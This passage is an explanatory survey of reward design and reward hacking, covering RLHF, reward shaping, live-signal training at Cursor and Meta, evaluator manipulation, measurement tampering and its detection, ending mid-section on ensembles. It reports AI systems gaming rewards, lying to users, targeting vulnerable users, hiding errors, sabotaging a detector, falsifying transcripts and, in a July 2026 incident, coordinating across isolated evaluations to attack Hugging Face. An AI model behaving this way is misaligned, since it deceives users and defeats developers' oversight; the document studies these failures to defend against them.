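Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The 28% increase in hearts therefore includes any the chatbot got by ending conversations early. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, because in a weighted sum enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply.

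### Comparisons collected while the agent trains

Developers can also learn the whole reward function from human feedback instead of weighting known signals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this with three processes running at once. The agent acted and learned from the current reward model, raters compared pairs of clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was retrained on all the comparisons so far. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and its score in the Bradley-Terry formula was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step.

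On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, though they had no reward function for backflips.

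In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score with a similar learning algorithm. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human raters rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset can fail because the labels don't cover behaviour the agent develops later. In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. Rater error can't explain this failure, because a program that knew the true score supplied the labels.

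These raters were judging effects, since they could see whether the robot landed on its feet. A two-second clip of the fitness agent would show almost none of its effects, so raters would have to compare months of records.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then optimizing it with reinforcement learning. For tasks too complex for people to judge unaided, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate the next agent. For example, a helper agent might summarize a year of fitness records. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two open problems: keeping the learned reward accurate in the situations the new agent reaches, and detecting deception by the agent or the reward model.

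RLHF for language models often relies on comparisons collected beforehand, but some newer systems have returned to learning during use. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a framework that learns from whatever follows an agent's action, such as a user's correction, the output of a tool or a change on the screen. It extracts both an evaluation of the action and guidance on what to do differently.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

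A developer who writes a reward usually has certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should take the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and trust it only as far as those situations allow. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward and $w^*$ the intended one, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\propto P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\,P(w^*), \qquad P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,V(\tilde w, w^*)\big).$$

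Here $V(\tilde w,w^*)$ is how well an agent trained on $\tilde w$ would score under $w^*$ in the environment the developer had in mind. The number $\beta$ is how good the agent assumes the developer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the fitness agent's developer tested only healthy users and wrote a reward that pays for walks. The agent considers three possible intentions, equally likely at first, and scores rest as 0 under all of them:

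| Intended reward | Walk, healthy user | Walk, injured user | Probability after seeing the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking is always good | +1 | +1 | 49% |
| Walking is good unless injured | +1 | −0.5 | 49% |
| Walking is always bad | −1 | −1 | 2% |

The last column is calculated with $\beta=3$, assuming that the developer could only reward walks or penalize them. A developer with either of the first two intentions would reward walks with probability $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or 95%. With the third intention, the probability is 5%. The written reward is therefore strong evidence against the third intention, but it can't distinguish between the first two, because both lead to the same recommendation for every healthy user.

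Suppose a user with an injured knee signs up. An agent that follows the written reward literally recommends a walk. An agent that averages over the three intentions also recommends a walk, which is worth about +0.22 on average. A cautious agent that drops the 2% case and judges each action by the worst remaining case recommends rest, though it still recommends walks to healthy users.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cautious planning of this kind in a simple grid world. The designer's training map had only grass, dirt and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious agents entered the lava less often than an agent that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading identified lava. The advantage was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each square as one of the familiar types.

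The method has serious limits, several of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar things even when they would have been good. The intended reward has to be among the candidates, and the experiments used only weighted sums as candidates. The agent also has to work out what behaviour each candidate would produce, which takes a lot of computation in anything much larger than a grid. The most useful part for a developer today may be Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' suggestion that the agent ask about cases the written reward leaves open. The fitness agent could ask whether walks still count when a user is injured.

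### Adding hints without changing the goal

A coding agent that gets a reward only when every test passes may fail for a long time before it learns anything. Its developer might add a bonus of 0.1 each time the agent makes a failing test pass. But the agent could then earn the bonus repeatedly by making the same test fail and then pass again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour scores best, and that a bonus at every step can favour prolonging the task.

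Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The developer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

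The potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't change which policy is best.

For the coding agent, let $\Phi$ be the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and let $\gamma=1$. The agent earns 0.6 for getting six of ten tests to pass and loses 0.6 if it breaks them again, so repeating the cycle earns nothing. If the agent stops with six tests passing, the potential drops to zero and it loses the 0.6. These intermediate rewards give the agent earlier feedback on its progress, but no lasting credit for a partial fix. A developer who wants to reward partial fixes has to change the underlying task reward.

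Human judgement can supply the potential $\Phi$ with little risk to the goal. For example, a coach could estimate how close a user is to running ten kilometres, and a bad estimate would slow the agent's learning without changing which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images, rather than a person, to supply the potential.

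The source of the potential may also improve during training, but this requires care. That paper cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, whereas *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. The terms still cancel if the value added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. If an update changes that value in between, a difference remains, and the agent might learn to exploit it.

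Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If an agent can earn full reward by deleting the tests, doing so remains one of the best policies after shaping. Shaping leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged, but a training run of limited length may still end with a poor policy that shaping made easy to find.

### Products trained on live user signals

Several companies have reported on training with users' behaviour as the reward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did so with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

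$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The numbers express a human judgement about how annoying a bad suggestion is. Cursor released new versions throughout the day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to collect fresh data for each training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

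In March 2026 Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The company said it could release a retrained version every five hours, after checking it on a set of benchmarks. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

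Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and fixed the problem by changing the reward.

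A reward model can still be useful when live signals are available. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used click rates from past advertisements to build pairs that differed only in their text. A reward model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict click rates directly. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the ad-writing model trained with this reward model raised click rates by 6.7% over a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Jiang and colleagues note that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

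In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training a video recommender on a reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and training it directly on users' behaviour raised it by 0.61%. Mixing the two raised watch time by only 0.12%, though it did as well as using behaviour alone on the number of videos viewed. The report argues that training directly on behaviour reduces reward hacking. This does remove the reward model's prediction errors, but people may watch a video for longer without being glad they did.

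*Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should learn continually, and that waiting for people to decide when to update them wastes useful feedback. Cursor's staff had to find and repair the faults in the reward, which is a reason to keep people involved in those decisions.

### Byrnes's critique of the two-level reward

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes criticizes Silver and Sutton's proposal. As in his argument about imitation, he is writing about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement.

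An agent trained on an environmental signal could raise it in ways its designers didn't intend. If it is rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If it is rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results, it could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's reported satisfaction to the reward gives the agent another signal to game, because it could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

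He then pictures the upper level as a small learning system that sets the weights on a hundred signals. He calls the set of possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination rewards dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

Finally, he expects the usual way of fixing a bad reward to stop working. Today, developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, and change the reward. A capable enough planner would foresee this and hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. (Whether developers can train an agent to accept correction is a separate problem.)

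Silver and Sutton's paper argues that people can correct a bad reward step by step. For example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them, but they admit that the approach comes with no guarantees. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research.

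The live products support both sides. Cursor's developers found two kinds of cheating and fixed them, which is the step-by-step correction that Silver and Sutton describe. Jackson and colleagues add that cheating is harder to hide from real users, who complain when the work isn't done, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. But user feedback alone was not enough. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often the agent made edits. At Meta, the feedback favoured the cheating because users responded to the goodbyes with hearts. The researchers recognized the problem by reading the conversations. An upper level that maximized hearts would have increased the weight that caused the problem.

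A two-level reward needs people who watch the agent's behaviour without relying on the signals or the satisfaction score. With such people, step-by-step correction works on current products, as Byrnes himself expects. We can't judge his claim about more capable agents from these products, because neither Composer nor Meta's chatbot showed any sign of planning to get around its developers' corrections.

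Byrnes's snake pit argument depends on what the agent can do. A fitness agent that can only send messages can't take the user's tracker, and with the wrong weights it will mostly give bad advice. Its developer can rule out many of Byrnes's examples by restricting its actions. Byrnes thinks this is a poor long-term plan, because it sets people against agents that keep getting better at finding ways around restrictions. Rewarding the agent only for the next hour's results would also limit its schemes, but the agent would then have no reason to plan a months-long training programme.

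Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists. He has not proved that every possible reward is dangerous, but he challenges readers to write one down so that he can show how an agent would game it. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he suggests looking beyond rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its effects. He thinks human social instincts respond partly to what a person is thinking, and that a reward for an AI agent might similarly draw on its internal activity. He also considers halting some of the training that shapes an agent's desires before those desires fit the reward too closely. But stopping early leaves the agent with whatever desires it has formed by then, and he offers no solution to this.

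## Protecting the human evaluator and the measuring instrument

Byrnes imagines a fitness agent that can earn reward without making anyone fitter, either by pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction or by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. The first is evaluator manipulation, which means misleading the person or model that judges the work to win reward. The second is measurement tampering, which means altering the sensors, tests or records that the training system uses to compute reward. A developer who replaces raters with tests removes much of the first risk but introduces the second, and a reward that mixes user reports with sensor readings is exposed to both.

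### Where the agent can intervene

Developers want the agent to raise its reward in only one way, by producing a better outcome. When a person supplies the reward, the path from action to reward runs as follows, with the agent's other openings marked underneath:

$$\text{action}\to\text{outcome}\to\underbrace{\text{what the rater sees}}_{\text{hide or select}}\to\underbrace{\text{what the rater believes}}_{\text{persuade}}\to\text{reward}$$

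When an instrument supplies the reward, the path is

$$\text{action}\to\text{outcome}\to\underbrace{\text{sensor reading or test result}}_{\text{falsify}}\to\underbrace{\text{reward function}}_{\text{rewrite}}\to\text{reward}$$

Suppose a coding agent has failed to fix a bug. If a rater judges the work, the agent can leave the error messages out of its summary or argue that the remaining failure has nothing to do with its patch. If the reward comes from a test suite instead, arguments have no effect, but the agent may be able to edit the tests or change what they report.

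Under standard RLHF, the agent learns to mislead people only so far as the reward model has picked up their weaknesses.

### Raters' errors before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after it was trained with RLHF. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The raters were 35 people hired through a freelancing site for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

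The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The table's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
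|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than random guessing, so the model's arguments on that task hurt accuracy more than they helped.

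The raters had not become careless. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, such a program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easier to find. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

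The programming result is directly relevant to environmental reward because the experiment used no reward model. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train one, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). The experiment is therefore closer to RLVR with few tests than to RLHF, and it still produced programs that fooled people. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. A more thorough test suite seems to protect both the reward and the people who later review the code.

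The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and only ten people judged the programs. The increase in the evaluators' error rates was barely significant by the usual standard ($p = 0.049$). A maintainer with an afternoon and a full test suite would do better than a student with ten minutes. But a developer who spot-checks a few outputs of a training run is in much the same position as those students.

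Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code on a secret cue. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Success at detecting planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find deception that arises from ordinary training.

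### Agents that single out vulnerable users

Paid raters usually judge someone else's conversation with the agent, whereas users judge their own, and the agent often knows something about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an agent does with that knowledge. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used another language model to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, received thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on the rated conversations.

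In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about errors. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Short-sighted training, which some researchers propose as a safeguard against manipulation, doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot was rewarded for the lie within one or two messages.

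In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of something harmful, such as violence or drug use. At first all of them rewarded approval, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward approval. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details about their character, and encouraged them while giving the others sound advice. If it had treated everyone alike, it would have lost reward from one group or the other.

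Such an agent is hard to detect with general tests. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the therapy chatbot's benchmark scores, but it was still harmful. When a second language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

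The users were simulated, often with background descriptions that explicitly labeled them gullible. Williams and colleagues report that targeting still appeared without that label, and argue that the result matters even if a real product has only a few such users. The fitness agent would have months of messages and sensor data about each person, much more than this chatbot had. An anonymous rater is a safer source of feedback in this one respect, because an agent that knows nothing about its judge can use only tricks that work on most people.

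OpenAI had a milder problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

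OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, and the full rollback took about a day. The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on users' ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward.

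### Judges who see only part of what happened

The booking chatbot could lie because users saw its messages but not the tool's output. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. Let $s$ be everything that happens in an episode and $G(s)$ its true value. The rater sees only $O(s)$, and forms a belief $B$ about which episodes could have produced it. The value that the rater assigns is

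$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which we can call $J_{\text{obs}}$, when the developer wanted the highest average of $G$, or $J$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates episodes under a policy, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then for any policy $\pi$,

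$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose one policy looks best and another is best, and each falls short by the other's standard. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it, and it must have a larger $E^+$, a smaller $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to correct an unfavourable impression, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants to prove it did the work. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

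In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the installation is optional and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 3, not trying is worth 0, a reported failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because somebody has to track it down later. The log is empty both when the agent hides a failure and when it doesn't try. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is hiding a failure.

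| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.2 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. It would keep doing so until the rater thought the probability that an empty log was hiding errors was above two in three.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the rater's limited view by including a model of the rater's beliefs in training. In small simulations, this produced the right policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been ready to hide an error, so the rater's choices contained no information about how bad the hiding was. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which is difficult outside a toy example.

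The theory assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, so it doesn't cover agents that report on their own work. For example, a coding agent could mislead the rater through its summary of a patch.

The equation above also applies when the judge isn't human. If a test suite gives a reward of 1 to every episode in which the tests pass, that reward can replace $G_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy that scores best without being best must again inflate its results or spend effort on appearances. However, a test suite will keep accepting the same false pass until somebody changes it, whereas a human rater who discovers one hidden failure can become more suspicious of empty logs.

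### Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how an agent can gain reward through the measuring instrument. They draw diagrams in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through whatever those decisions affect, to the reward. The agent can have an incentive to interfere with something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. Even then, the agent may have no incentive, depending on the details.

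Their diagrams separate two kinds of tampering. The agent can alter the reward function, for example by editing the program that computes the reward. Or it can alter the input, so that an intact program works from false information. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without moving. Both differ from ordinary gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward without tampering with the reward function or its input, as when a patch passes tests by recognizing their inputs. A patch that rewrites the tests is tampering.

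To illustrate the first kind, Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who will correct the function, or step on switches that change what it rewards. A standard agent sets the switches to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

The remedy they examine is to have the agent judge each plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. If $\theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, an agent planning at time $k$ would maximize

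$$\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_t).$$

Changing the later functions then gives the agent no direct reward, but it can still matter because those functions will govern the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account tries to preserve its present function, so in the grid it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions has no reason to protect or change that function, so it doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

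Input tampering needs a different remedy, because an intact reward function can still receive false data. One proposal bases the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An agent that has stuck a picture of a diamond on its camera still needs an accurate estimate to act, and that estimate contains no diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly. Otherwise, the agent can game the interpretation.

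The guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They don't help a developer choose a good reward. They also concern agents that plan with an explicit reward function, which language models in RLVR generally don't do. If the coding agent edits a test by chance and gets the reward, training reinforces the editing, whether or not the agent planned it.

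For the coding agent, the nearest practical equivalent is to keep the tests outside its sandbox and score the final patch with a clean copy of them. This protects the reward function, but the patch still runs during the tests and may be able to falsify their results, for example by exiting early with a success status. The fitness agent's reward function would probably sit on a company server, away from the user's tracker, so the more likely danger is false input.

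If user feedback trains the reward function, as in Silver and Sutton's two-level design, an agent that manipulates the user also tampers with its own future reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering.

### Detecting a falsified measurement

Detecting tampering would help a developer who can't rule it out. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test whether a model's internal activity reveals tampering. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden fact that the measurements should reveal. In the trusted examples, which stand for behaviour that people understand, the measurements are always right. The untrusted examples include fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. A detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without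 access to the hidden fact for any untrusted example. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | What a fake positive looks like | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program removes a diamond from a vault and fakes the vault's readings | Four detectors beat the simple baselines |
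| Generated stories | An AI in a story misses a profit target and deceives the auditor | The best detector clearly beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits to a text imitate the edits that a certain condition should trigger | The best detector beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No detector did significantly better than the baselines |

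The ceiling is the performance of a classifier trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the four detectors are nowhere near this ceiling on the first dataset, and in another that they are close to it.

The main detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict that a reading will be positive after a theft, the model may need to represent both the theft and the trick that hides it. The researchers then use a probe to look for that information. The most successful approach on the stories and the text properties trains a probe on cases where the measurements disagree. If one reading shows the diamond in place and another shows it missing, somebody has probably tried to fake the readings and only partly succeeded. Once the probe has learned to recognize such attempts, the researchers can use it to look for them in cases where all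 the readings agree.

Two other probes also did fairly well on the stories. One learns to distinguish untrusted positives from trusted ones, on the guess that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. The other first removes the direction that represents "all measurements are positive" from the model's internal activity, so that the probe can't simply learn to repeat the measurements.

The detectors failed on function correctness, the dataset most like the coding agent's task, but the test was hard. The model could barely predict the test results, scoring 0.77 on individual tests against 0.97 on the diamond readings, so there was less for a probe to find. The dataset also had no cases in which a failed attempt at tampering left strong evidence. By Everitt's definition, a wrong program that passes its tests hasn't tampered with anything, so the failure is better evidence about thin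 test suites than about test suites an agent has edited.

The datasets were fixed, so no agent could learn to evade the detectors. Adding a detector's verdict to the reward would train the agent to evade that detector.

### From cheating on tests to broader misconduct

Wang and colleagues expect agents to progress from misleading a judge to tampering with the environment as they become more capable and optimization pressure increases. They also suggest that training on small shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. If so, the habit could spread to situations unrelated to tests.

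The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks vulnerable to those cheats, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests and pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts.

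Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the broader misconduct disappeared. One interpretation is that the model had previously learned to see itself as a system that breaks rules, and that permission to cheat removed the reason to draw that conclusion.

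The researchers taught the model the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work, so we can't infer from the study how often an ordinary training run ends this way. The result is still a reason for developers to fix a hackable test, even when the cheating itself does little damage.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, and an automatic scorer decided whether they had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to an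 attempt to cheat the scorer. Most of the agents seem to have been trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

The cheating usually started with agents whose tasks were, by mistake, impossible. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the expected answer without doing the work. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got it, so they put a great deal of effort into making the record look right. More than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied contained falsified command results. These falsifications were small trials that a reader would easily notice, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts.

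Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a false entry written to fool a scorer will also fool a person reading the transcript, so measurement tampering can mislead a rater whom the agent never tried to persuade. The episode is also a reason to be wary of rewarding agents for how their work looks in a log, because merely expecting such a check led agents to falsify the log.

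This was an evaluation, so the agents' successes were not being used for training. But agents had misused the same internal system before. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and Greenblatt adds that this happened during training. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that the earlier training run, with its automatic reward, is the main explanation for what went wrong. This is plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine that run.

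People also had a chance to stop the evaluations earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation under way. The tool worked, but staff underestimated what the alert meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

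METR took no payment for its outside account, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The transcripts and messages provide good evidence that agents tried to falsify their records, but exact counts of how many agents did what are less certain.

### Defences against each failure

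The booking chatbot and OpenAI's agents often faced tasks they couldn't complete, under a reward or score that gave credit only for success. Developers can remove impossible tasks where they find them, and give some credit for accurately reporting failure. The credit has to be small, or an agent may learn to give up early, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

Better-informed raters are a good defence against manipulation when the evidence is intact. A rater with more time, better tools and access to the full log can find an error that the agent left out of its summary. But if the agent has falsified the log so that a failure and a success look identical, even an expert can't use it to tell them apart. A rater who thought success had a 60% chance before reading the log should still think so afterwards. To do better, the rater needs evidence that the agent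 couldn't alter, such as a fresh run of the program on another machine or the airline's own record of a booking.

| Defence | Against a misled rater | Against an altered measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and results where the agent can't change them | Helps, if raters read them | Helps |
| Audit a sample of the work using independent evidence | Helps | Helps |
| Remove impossible tasks and give some credit for admitting failure | Probably helps | Probably helps |
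| Give raters more time, better tools and a fuller view | Helps | No help if the record is false |
| Keep information about the rater from the agent | Prevents targeting, but not tricks that work on most people | No effect |
| Allow for what raters can't see when fitting the reward | Worked in three of Lang and colleagues' four toy cases | No effect |
| Score the work with a clean copy of the tests | No effect on persuasion | Stops edits to the tests, but not false input |
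| Combine several sensors or tests | Little effect | Helps if the agent can't alter them all |
| Have a second model veto bad training examples | Mixed, and led to subtler manipulation in one of Williams and colleagues' settings | Fails if the second model relies on a false record |
| Look for deception in the model's internal activity | Little better than chance in Wen and colleagues' test | Mixed results in Roger and colleagues' datasets, with no test against an agent trained to evade detection |

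## Combining several reward models, tests or sensors

A coding agent can exploit a gap in one test suite until someone notices it. If the reward also depends on a second suite written by someone else, a patch that exploits the gap will probably fail the second suite. A group of models that score the same work is called an ensemble, and most of the evidence on ensembles comes from reward models. The method carries over well to tests and sensors, but it can't correct errors that all the members share.

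### Mean, minimum and penalized mean

Suppose a developer trains $k$ reward models, and they give an answer the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The developer can combine the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean less a penalty for disagreement:

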